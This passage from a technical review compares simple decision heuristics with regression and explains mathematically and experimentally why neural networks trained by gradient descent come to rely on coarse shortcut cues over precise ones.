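The calculation uses the coarse cue's validity and discrimination rate among the cases that the precise cue leaves undecided. Figures measured over all cases give the right result only if they don't depend on whether the precise cue discriminates, and they often do depend on it. Suppose the coarse cue discriminates equally often everywhere and has an overall validity of 0.7, but is right 86% of the time where the precise cue discriminates and 66% elsewhere. The rule's accuracy is then 68.2% rather than 70.8%. The last column also assumes that the change affects only the coarse cue's validity, but the precise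 cue might go missing more often at the same time.

### Redundant cues

Stopping at the first useful cue, as take-the-best does, makes little difference if the later cues would mostly have agreed with it. Lee and Zhang measured this agreement by comparing each city cue with the combined evidence from all the others. The exposition-site cue disagreed with the rest in about 8% of the city pairs it discriminated between, and the soccer cue in about 28% of its pairs. They conclude that further search is unlikely to change take-the-best's early decisions if the most useful cues come first and the cues are correlated; both conditions are often necessary.

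*Robustness through sparsity*, by Parpart, Schulz and Love, starts from earlier findings that take-the-best suits highly redundant cues, including those of Dieckmann and Rieskamp (2007). In Dieckmann and Rieskamp's simulations, rules that used only the most important information were as accurate as rules that used everything when redundancy was high, but less accurate when it was low. They then ran two experiments to test whether people adapt to redundancy. Participants repeatedly judged which of two options, described by several cues, had the higher value. Simple rules predicted their behavior better when the cues were highly redundant, even when participants had no earlier chance to learn from feedback how accurate each strategy was.

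According to Hogarth and Karelaia, experiments by Arndt Bröder and others provide evidence that people use processes like take-the-best, but not exclusively. Lee and Zhang add that people sometimes look for two or three reasons before they decide. So a person whose behavior fits take-the-best in one task may not use it in others.

Parpart, Schulz and Love also tested why redundancy helps. They kept the validities of six cues fixed, between 0.89 and 0.56, and raised the average correlation between the cues from about 0.1 to 0.7. At high correlations, take-the-best predicted new cases better than logistic regression, a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They conclude that take-the-best benefits from using few cues. A popular alternative explanation is that it ignores correlations and so cannot misestimate them, but tallying and naive Bayes ignore them too, and neither had the same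 advantage. Tallying did badly, and it has an obvious problem with redundant cues, because it counts the same mistake five times if five weak cues are near copies of one another. Naive Bayes, which also did not gain the advantage, combines all the cues as if each were independent evidence.

Redundancy only partly explains why take-the-best does well. It still did well when Hogarth and Karelaia made the cues uncorrelated by giving every possible combination of cue values equal frequency. Its performance depended on how often a dataset contained pairs in which weaker cues should jointly overrule a stronger one. Three of the four real datasets with three cues contained no such pairs.

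### The contest over 20 datasets

The best-known evidence for simple rules comes from a contest that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999. It covered 20 datasets from biology, economics, sociology and other fields, with questions such as which of two houses sold for more. They set up each rule on a random half of the data, tested it on the other half and repeated this 1,000 times. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig report the results in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (2010).

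| Rule | Cues reduced to yes or no | Original cue values |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 65% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |

Take-the-best beat regression by three points when the researchers reduced every cue to yes or no, for example by replacing a house's floor area with whether it was above the median. With the original values, the two tied. These results are good evidence that simple rules can match regression, but weaker evidence that they are better.

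All the rules Hogarth and Karelaia compared also treat many of the pairs alike, so those pairs don't help in comparing the rules. In these pairs, which made up 67% of the total on average, either one option was at least as good on every cue and better on at least one, or the two options had identical cue values. A rule that picks the clear winner where there is one and guesses otherwise scored 68% on held-out data, at most five points behind the others. Similar overall scores can therefore hide large differences in how rules handle conflicting cues.

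### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that using less information can make judgments more accurate as well as faster. The usual explanation divides a rule's prediction error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain if one averaged the rule's predictions over many training samples. Variance measures how much the predictions change from sample to sample. A simple rule may have more bias, but it often has less variance because it has fewer quantities to estimate.

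A small case shows when this pays. Let

truth = cue 1 + 0.2 × cue 2 + noise,

where the cues and the noise all have a variance of 1. A regression on both cues estimates two weights from n examples, which adds about 2/n to its squared error. A regression on cue 1 alone estimates one weight and adds only 1/n, but it misses whatever cue 2 contributes on its own, which is 0.04 × (1 − ρ²) if the cues correlate at ρ. Dropping cue 2 therefore reduces the error if

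n < 1 / (0.04 × (1 − ρ²)).

With uncorrelated cues, this means fewer than 25 examples. At a correlation of 0.95, it means fewer than about 256, because cue 1 already contains most of the information in cue 2.

Real datasets show the same dependence on sample size. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig repeated the comparison on 19 of the datasets with training sets of only two to ten objects. Take-the-best with original cue values reached 74% accuracy when trained on seven objects, close to the 76% it reached when trained on half the data. With yes-or-no cues, regression was no more accurate than take-the-best with a random cue order at any training size.

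In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) found that take-the-best beat regression on the house-price dataset after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. They agree that regression overfits small samples, but deny that the remedy is to ignore information. They argue that simple rules work because they act like strong prior assumptions that roughly fit the environment.

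They start from ridge regression, which chooses weights that minimize

squared error on the training data + θ × sum of the squared weights.

A larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior belief that the weights are small. Parpart, Jones and Love add the assumption that the direction of each cue is known. As the prior strengthens, all the weights shrink toward zero but their ratios approach 1. In the limit, the model makes the same decisions as tallying, and the training data no longer affect them. A different prior, which suppresses the correlations between cues, leads to take-the-best if the decision uses only the strongest resulting signal. In both cases, weakening the prior gradually turns the simple rule into regression.

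This let them test priors of intermediate strength. In all 20 datasets and at every training size they tried, such a prior beat both tallying and regression. The same was true of the model that leads to take-the-best. This is strong evidence against the claim that throwing information away is the best one can do. But somebody has to choose the strength of the prior, and a person with ten examples may not know which strength is right, so take-the-best can still be a sensible choice even if it isn't the best possible one.

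Using few cues doesn't always keep variance low, either. Hoffrage, Garcia-Retamero and Czienskowski (2005), in *The Robustness of the Take The Best Configural Heuristic*, created artificial environments in which the answer depended on whether exactly one of two features was present. Neither feature was informative alone, so take-the-best, the simplest rule, picked cues that had looked useful by chance. It overfitted the most, with accuracy falling by 13.6 points between training and test, to no better than guessing. A version that treated the relevant pairs of features as single cues lost only 2.4 points. A version that considered every possible pair, by far the most complex, lost 4.0.

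### New samples and changed environments

Supporters of simple rules often make a broader claim than the contest can test. The claim, as Lee and Zhang describe it, is that complicated strategies often fail in new or altered environments, while simple ones that focus on a few stable features are likely to succeed. *Homo Heuristicus* likewise describes a biased mind as more robust under uncertainty. The contest can't test this claim because the held-out houses came from the same market as the training houses, so each cue was about equally valid in both halves. A rule can do well in such a test because its estimates are steady, even if it relies on a cue that would fail elsewhere.

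Suppose we fit three regressions to 100 examples in which the two cues correlate at 0.95. The correlation then falls to zero, but the outcome still depends on the cues in the same way. The table gives the squared error that each regression adds to the unavoidable noise of 1.

| Cues used | New sample, same environment | After the correlation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Cue 1 only | 0.01 | 0.09 |
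| Cue 2 only | 0.11 | 1.91 |

Using cue 1 alone works better than using both cues, before and after the change, because 100 examples are too few to separate such similar cues. But a simple rule's robustness depends heavily on which cue it keeps, since using cue 2 alone is just as simple and fails badly. In training, the two cues correlate with the truth at 0.76 and 0.74, so a small sample can easily favor the wrong one.

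Whether a simple rule works also depends on what it simplifies. Suppose five cues always favor one of two options, are each right 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Take-the-best follows one cue and is right 70% of the time, while tallying counts all five equally and is right 84% of the time. If the cue that take-the-best follows becomes right only 40% of the time, so does take-the-best, but tallying is still right 76% of the time because it also uses the other four cues. Tallying would lose most of this protection if the cues were redundant and failed together.

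Getting a cue's direction wrong usually does more harm than misranking the cues. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig examined which errors from tiny samples hurt take-the-best. Its accuracy correlated at most 0.2 with how well the sample reproduced the true order of the cues. With two training objects, its accuracy correlated between 0.6 and 0.7 with the number of cues whose direction the sample got right. Sampling caused these errors, but a change in the data can also reverse a cue. In the fallback example, the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 reverses the coarse cue, so it now favors the wrong answer more often than the right one.

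Studies that predict later events come closer to testing real change. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) cites several. One rule predicts that customers will keep buying if they have bought something in the past nine months. Its error was 23% for an airline and 17% for a clothing company, compared with 27% and 25% for a more complex statistical model. For an online CD retailer, the two had equal error. A small decision tree also did about as well as logistic regression at predicting which banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. These tests are more demanding than a random split, but nobody controlled what changed, so they cannot show which cues became less valid.

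### Google Flu Trends and the recency rule

The most detailed comparison concerns Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu-related doctor visits in the US from searches. The first version combined 45 search variables and missed the 2009 swine flu. Google then expanded the model to about 160 variables, and the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google shut down Flu Trends in 2015.

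Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a *recency rule*, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the recency rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. A regression that used only last week's figure and was refitted every week did about as well as the recency rule. With the official figures as first released, the regression did slightly better, with an average error of 0.24 points, compared with 0.27 for the recency rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

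The official flu count is a precise cue that arrives a week late, while searches are a coarse cue but up to date. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues suggest that news reports led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, which would have weakened the link between searches and illness. They also note that Google trained the model on years in which flu peaked in winter, whereas swine flu spread in summer. They see the result as support for an "unstable-world principle", according to which simple rules tend to do well when the future may differ unpredictably from the past, and complex rules tend to do well in stable conditions.

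Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, replies that the recency rule won because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose the share of visits that are for flu jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. A model with the old average built in will predict about three points too low every week until someone updates it. The recency rule makes that error once and then predicts 5%. Its predictions are noisier, though, because each one repeats last week's random fluctuation. It also fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its prediction is always half the true figure.

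One of Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues' own results supports Castle. They tested an equally simple rule that repeats the figure from a year earlier, and it missed the swine flu and had an average error of 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Google Flu Trends. Google's model also adapted slowly. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) concludes that declining accuracy over time played a major role in the model's failure in the 2011–2012 season, and counts only one update, in 2009. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues count three, but some of those were still years apart.

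The search data were still useful when combined with recent flu figures. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) used both in a model that outperformed every earlier search-based model, including the last version of Google Flu Trends. A coarse cue can therefore improve predictions if a precise one keeps correcting them.

Both the recency rule and this combined model need a steady supply of correct answers. A fixed classifier usually gets none after training. The face-only fever model would keep flagging flushed people at the gym as feverish unless someone checked its answers against thermometer readings and retrained it.

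## Why training favors one cue over another: the mathematics

A fixed classifier's cue weights don't change after training, so its behavior when cues later conflict depends on how training set them. Most models learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly measures the model's error on the training examples and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Gradient descent can give two cues very different weights even when they predict the label equally well.

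### Two perfect cues of different size

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose two features always match it, but the first is three times larger:

x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y.

A linear model computes output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers with the sign of the output. Both weights start at zero, and training reduces half the squared difference between output and label. Because y² = 1, multiplying the output by the label gives the same number for every example:

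m = 3w₁ + w₂.

The model fits the data perfectly when m = 1. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, each step makes these changes:

change in w₁ = η × 3 × (1 − m)

change in w₂ = η × 1 × (1 − m)

Each training step changes w₁ three times as much as w₂, so w₁ stays three times as large. Training stops when 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The larger feature then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and the smaller one 0.1. A larger feature has both a larger weight and a larger input value, so a feature a times larger than the other supplies a² / (a² + 1) of the output. When the features conflict, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows the larger feature.

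Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data equally well, including w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which ignore the larger feature. Because it starts from zero, gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, here 0.10. Further training does not change the weights, because the error is already zero.

The result changes when the two features sometimes conflict. Suppose the smaller feature is always right and the larger one is right 99% of the time, like the thermometer and the flush in the fever clinic. There is now a single best solution, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. But the part of the error that both features can remove shrinks about 280 times as fast as the part that only the smaller feature can remove. With a learning rate of 0.05, the model is close to the 90:10 split within ten steps, but needs 326 steps before it follows the smaller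 feature in a conflict. If the larger feature is right only 90% of the time, the model needs 32 steps.

The toy model also leaves out noise, features that a linear rule cannot use, and networks with several layers.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's availability, or how easy it is to extract, depends partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data to vary availability separately from predictivity. For each example, they drew a label and two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each value follows a bell curve whose center is positive for one label and negative for the other. The farther apart the centers are, the more often the value's sign gives the right label. They then multiplied each value by an amplification factor and embedded both in an input of 100 numbers. Amplification makes a feature larger in the input without making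 it a better predictor.

Some reliance on a shortcut can be right when the core feature is correct only 90% of the time, because the shortcut can add information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with the best possible classifier for the same data. In their setup, the core and shortcut values also correlate at 0.6 among examples with the same label. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and using the shortcut raises accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.7%. They defined a model's shortcut bias as how much more closely its answers follow the shortcut than the core feature, minus the same figure for the best classifier.

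When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even though it predicted less well. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units such as ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. An image classifier behaved similarly when the features were the colors of a circle and a square, and the shape with the shortcut color took up more of the picture. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its color made the classifier rely on the bird more often.

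The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a linear model over a fixed set of features. It implies that a ReLU network with two equally predictive features is always biased toward the more available one. This result gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the effect appears only in the ninth derivative of the theory's sensitivity measure.

They also prove that linear networks have no such bias. This is consistent with the two-feature derivation because the theorem is only about whether rescaling a feature changes the learned function, after adjusting for the function's overall size. In the linear case there is only one function to learn, so rescaling cannot change it. That function still weights features by their size, as in the derivation. The linear models in the experiments showed little bias, probably because the two features varied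 separately enough for the data to determine the weights.

### Simplicity bias

A cue can also be hard to use because its relation to the label is complicated. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one label and negative for the other, and four if the feature's values alternate between the labels in five bands.

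A feature that is 0 for one label and equally often −1 or +1 for the other determines the label perfectly, but the average product of feature and label is zero. A linear model starting from zero would therefore leave the feature's weight unchanged. A ReLU network can represent the rule, but a feature linearly related to the label produces a much larger gradient at first. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer trained on both kinds of feature relies almost entirely on the linear one.

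Their experiments showed the same preference in larger networks. They shuffled a feature across test examples to break its link to the label and checked whether the network's answers changed. When the data had one linear feature and 249 banded ones, shuffling all the banded features did not affect how well the network separated the labels, while shuffling the linear one reduced its performance to chance. In another test, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

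The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less accurate. They used a linear feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored banded features that were always right. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data but only about 95% on new data, so they must have memorized many of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined features more generally and established the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

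### Gradient starvation

Training picks up the simpler cue first, and another mechanism, *gradient starvation*, may keep the model from ever learning the other cue equally well. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The cause lies in the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Let the *margin* m be the label times the output, so that it is positive when the answer is right. With two labels, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and an example pulls on the weights with a strength of

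1 / (1 + e^m).

An example's pull on the model is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5, so examples that the model already gets right with confidence hardly affect it.

Suppose a model in the fever clinic learns the flush first. At the start, the 1,000 patients pull on the thermometer's weight with a total strength of 500. The flush then produces a margin of m for the 990 patients whose cues agree and −m for the ten whose cues conflict. Its weight stops growing when the two groups' pulls balance:

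990 / (1 + e^m) = 10 / (1 + e^(−m)), so e^m = 99 and m = 4.6.

By then, the total pull toward the thermometer has fallen to about 20, half of it from the ten conflict cases. The model can still learn to use the thermometer, but 25 times more slowly. Without the conflict cases, the margin would keep growing and the pull would fall toward zero.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) made the idea precise by defining one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and share examples, using the same wide-network approximation as Hermann and colleagues. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on two crescents of points that only a curved boundary could separate. When they moved the crescents slightly so that a nearly straight boundary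 was enough, the network stopped using the vertical axis. Longer training and several standard remedies did not help.

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalizes large outputs. This limits the margin, so examples keep producing gradients that train the weaker cue. They tested it on recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

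A test with colored digits is weaker evidence for starvation. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 24% to 68% on test data that reversed the relation between color and label. But the training labels were so noisy that shape could predict them correctly at most 75% of the time, while color did so 80% or 90% of the time, so an ideal classifier for the training data would have used color too. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the method on the reversed data, which a developer would not normally have.

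### Geometric and statistical skews

These accounts explain why training favors a coarse cue when it is larger, simpler or more predictive. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two reasons why models use a coarse cue even when it has none of these advantages. In their tasks, a linear rule on the precise cue is always right, while the coarse cue is sometimes wrong.

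The *geometric skew* concerns borderline cases. Suppose a classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. For linear models, gradient descent approaches this solution in the long run. Suppose also that the precise cue is as weak as 0.1 in some of the many examples where the cues agree, but at least 1 in the few where they conflict. The coarse cue always has size 1.

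| Solution | Weight on precise cue | Weight on coarse cue | Overall size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise cue only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both cues | 1.82 | 0.82 | 2.0 |

Using both cues allows much smaller weights, so training produces that solution. If the coarse cue later points the wrong way in a borderline case, the margin is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, and the answer is wrong. The weighted fever model has the same flaw, because its ten conflict cases in training were all clear-cut.

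Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images requires larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases. A small group of conflict cases therefore needs smaller weights than the whole dataset. If r is the size of the weights needed for the conflict cases divided by the size needed for all the data, the weight on the coarse cue lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. At r = 0.01 it is at least 0.8, and at r = 0.9 it is at most 0.11. At r = 0.25 the bounds are 0 and 3, a range too wide to be informative.

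The *statistical skew* comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose both cues have a size of 1, with no borderline cases, and the coarse cue is right 99% of the time. The long-run solution ignores the coarse cue. Early in training, though, most examples push its weight up, and later on the examples have too little effect to remove it quickly. Under a closely related loss, e^(−m), the training equations have an exact solution. After 1,000 units of training time, the coarse cue's weight is 43% of the precise cue's, and after a million units it is still 19%. The model gets ordinary conflict cases right throughout, but at 1,000 units a coarse cue 2.4 times stronger than usual would overrule the precise one.

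To test this effect separately, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on images in which the coarse cue agreed with the label half the time. They then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies left the geometry unchanged because they added no new borderline cases. The networks still relied more on the coarse cue.

### What newer theory confirms and revises

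The earlier proofs relied on linear models, fixed features or a few steps of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) covers a nonlinear network trained for much longer. The label depends on whether exactly one of two features is positive. This is an XOR rule, the kind on which take-the-best did no better than guessing. A third feature, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples.

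The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The XOR rule also grows at first, but from a much smaller start. Once the shortcut produces large margins, it suppresses further learning of the rule. If examples where the cues conflict are rare enough, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them and right on nearly all the examples where the cues agree. This happens even when the data would have been enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. The result confirms both simplicity bias and gradient starvation in a network whose features change during training.

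With a fixed share of conflict cases, the outcome can reverse. In simulations, some units picked up the XOR rule after about 500 steps, and the network could eventually classify both groups correctly. It had split into separate parts for the rule and the shortcut, and it never fully lost the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for when the rule overtakes the shortcut in a single idealized unit:

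time = log(√g / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), where g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

and s is the initial strength of the rule. If s is 0.01, the time is 13 units when 10% of examples are conflict cases, 59 when 1% are and 404 when 0.1% are. The formula ignores interactions between units, so it is only a rough guide to a whole network.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, look at the amount of data instead. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

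total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example from the rule's errors.

Suppose a rule based on the precise cue takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a coarse rule but makes no errors. If the coarse rule is right 99% of the time, encoding its errors takes an extra 0.081 bits per example, so the precise rule gives a shorter total description after about 24,800 examples. If the coarse rule is right 90% of the time, this happens after about 4,300 examples.

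Marty and colleagues tested the idea on colored digits, estimating each rule's complexity from how quickly a network learned it. The predicted and observed points at which networks switched rules correlated at 0.976 across their configurations. The theory also implies that simplicity bias can help. When the images carried watermarks that predicted the labels very well but took many examples to learn, the networks used the digit's shape with moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more. The theory compares rules that each use a separate cue, but Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real networks switch gradually and may mix cues.

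*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies gradient starvation to transformers, the networks behind most language models, and argues that grammatical patterns slow the learning of meaning because the loss is more sensitive to grammar. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that fixed-feature networks learn a strong and frequent misleading feature faster early in training.

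### From positional shortcut to induction head

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can favor a precise cue over a coarse one even without conflict cases, if the training data are varied enough. The previous calculations made this seem unlikely.

They trained a small transformer to copy a token, the unit of text a language model processes. A special trigger token appears twice in each sequence, and after its second appearance the model must produce the token that followed the first. With T as the trigger and x as the answer, a training sequence might be

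a b c T x d e f T → x.

In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between x and the second trigger. Here this gap is three. The model can therefore use a *positional shortcut*: when the second trigger is at position 9, copy the token at position 5. It can also use an *induction head*, a mechanism that searches for the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. Both rules are always right in training. They conflict only when the gaps differ, as in

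a T x b c d e f T.

The induction head still gives x, but the positional shortcut gives c.

Varying the gap length weakens the shortcut, because each length needs its own link between two positions, and only sequences with that gap strengthen it. All sequences strengthen the induction head's link from a trigger to the token after its earlier occurrence. The two-feature derivation shows the same effect if the larger cue comes in K equally common versions, with one in each example. The larger cue's share of the output is then 9 / (9 + K) instead of 90%. With more than nine versions, the smaller cue outweighs the larger one whenever they conflict, even though they never conflict in the training data.

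Kawata and colleagues measure variety by the *max-sum ratio*. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, then

R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of all values of q(ℓ)/ℓ.

The formula divides by ℓ because longer sequences produce weaker links. If gaps from 3 to 8 are equally frequent, the common factor cancels, and R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.27.

| Gaps in training | R |
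|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 6, equally often | 0.41 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15, equally often | 0.20 |
| 1 to 6, in proportion to length | 0.17 |

The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both inversely proportional to the number of different triggers. The trained model copies correctly for every combination of gaps that fits its maximum length if R is below the lower threshold, and fails on some sequences if R is above the upper one. More triggers make the task harder because each trigger gets only part of the training signal for the induction head, while the position links work for all of them. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to determine whether 0.27 is low enough in a particular case.

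Long gaps reduce R efficiently. If the threshold for ten triggers is taken as 1/10, equally common gaps would have to range from 1 to 12,367, or only from 10 to 26. But longer sequences take more processing. Kawata and colleagues calculate that processing per sequence is lowest with gaps from 1 to the number of triggers, each used in proportion to its length.

The proof covers a single-layer transformer whose input at each position includes the previous token, information that normally takes another layer to obtain. Each of the two weight matrices gets only one large gradient step, so the theorem describes which mechanism starts out stronger and does not establish whether further training would change the result. In an experiment with a three-layer transformer and ordinary training, more varied gaps again led to better copying on new sequences, but the transition was less sharp.

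### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | More varied data | A larger or easier coarse cue | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Not covered | Can outweigh better predictivity | Not covered |
| Simplicity bias | More complex cues do not help | Simple shape matters most | Proof covers only early training |
| Gradient starvation | Conflict cases keep the precise cue's signal alive | Weakens the response to the precise cue | No help in the crescent test |
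| Geometric skew | Helps if it adds borderline conflict cases | Makes the coarse cue cheaper to use | No help |
| Statistical skew | Helps if it adds conflict cases, even copies | Not the cause | Helps very slowly |
| XOR theory | Conflict cases speed up recovery | Simple cue comes first | Can help if conflict cases are common enough |
| Compression | Makes the coarse rule costlier if it errs more | Delays the switch to the precise cue | Not covered |
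| Induction-head threshold | Can favor the precise cue without conflict cases | Concentrated position links favor the shortcut | Not covered |

Conflict cases, the examples that a simple feature gets wrong, explain much of the disagreement about training time. The crescent data had none, so no example penalized the network for ignoring the vertical axis. But conflict cases do not guarantee that a network will eventually learn better features. Shah and colleagues' networks had many conflict cases and still did not learn them. Memorization is a likely reason, since those networks trained on the same examples repeatedly. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trained on new examples at every step, so it could not rely on memorization.

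The two skews need different remedies. Copying the ten conflict cases in the fever clinic 99 times would balance the two groups and remove the statistical skew, but it would leave the geometric skew in place, because copies of clear-cut cases are still clear-cut. To remove that skew, the clinic would need conflict cases with readings near 38.3 °C.

In Kawata and colleagues' task, a model still learns the shortcut, however much data it gets, if the gap length never varies. The compression account also favors the induction head when gaps vary, because one copying rule takes less space to describe than a list of position rules. But it doesn't obviously explain why the shortest gaps should count most, as they do in the max-sum ratio.

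The least settled question is how much the favored cue depends on the training algorithm. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent on the whole dataset favors shortcuts, while the random variation from training on small batches favors core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network trained in batches learns the shortcut. The two results may be compatible, because the proof requires very large batches, which add little random variation, and covers a limited training time rather than the long run. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealized version of Muon, a newer training algorithm. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, whereas the idealized Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first.

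## Experiments that control how often cues agree in training

Theories of training make predictions about quantities that experimenters don't control in ordinary datasets, such as the number of examples where two cues disagree. Experimenters can set these quantities by building the training data themselves. They choose a precise cue that defines the label, add a coarse cue, and fix how often the two agree. After training, they test the model on examples where the cues disagree and on inputs with one cue removed.

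Cases where the cues conflict show which cue a model follows, while removing a cue shows what the model can do without it, so the two tests can give different results. Suppose one fever model can read only faces, while another can also read the thermometer but follows the face whenever the two disagree. Both fail every conflict case. If the patients cover their faces, the model that can read the thermometer is right and the other has to guess.

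### Texture against shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, tended to classify the pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, are biased toward texture.

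Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The texture also carried color and pieces of outline from its own class. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape.

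Burgert and colleagues removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They smoothed each picture with a filter to remove texture, or cut it into a grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy shape. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, kept 80% of its original accuracy after the smoothing and 83% after the pieces of a 3-by-3 grid were shuffled. It kept only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, while people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the first ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape.

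The comparison also has a weakness, because the filter and the shuffling differ in strength. By the study's own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more from the shuffling. The networks in both studies had also learned from ordinary photographs, so nobody knew how often texture and shape had agreed with the label in training.

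### Training sets in which every cue is right

Scimeca and colleagues made every cue match the correct label in 100% of training examples. On drawings of simple shapes, a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer almost always followed color. They scored about 33%, which is chance, when shape, size or orientation defined the right answer. A ResNet also relied mostly on color, but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left color out, the networks relied on size instead.

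All three types of network preferred color, and the ranking hardly changed across ten random starting points. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity, because a color rule takes less information to describe and far more settings of a network's weights implement it.

On photographs of faces, the networks used ethnicity more than gender or age. But none of these cues fully explained their perfect accuracy on images where all three agreed, so the networks had probably also found a cue that nobody had labeled.

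### Raising the match rate

When every cue is always right in training, an experiment can show which cue a model prefers, but not how many conflicting examples it takes to overcome that preference. To find out, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often two cues agreed in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a faint texture over pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own texture. The object always determined the label, and the texture matched the label at a set rate. Park and colleagues call this rate "cue precision", although texture is the coarse cue here.

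One set of experiments used seven fixed representations of each picture: the raw pixels and the outputs of six pretrained networks. Only a simple classifier, called a probe, was trained on each representation. The table gives averages over all seven.

| Match rate | Accuracy, matched images | Accuracy, conflict images | Share of conflict images on which the probe followed texture | Accuracy, texture removed |
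|---|---|---|---|---|
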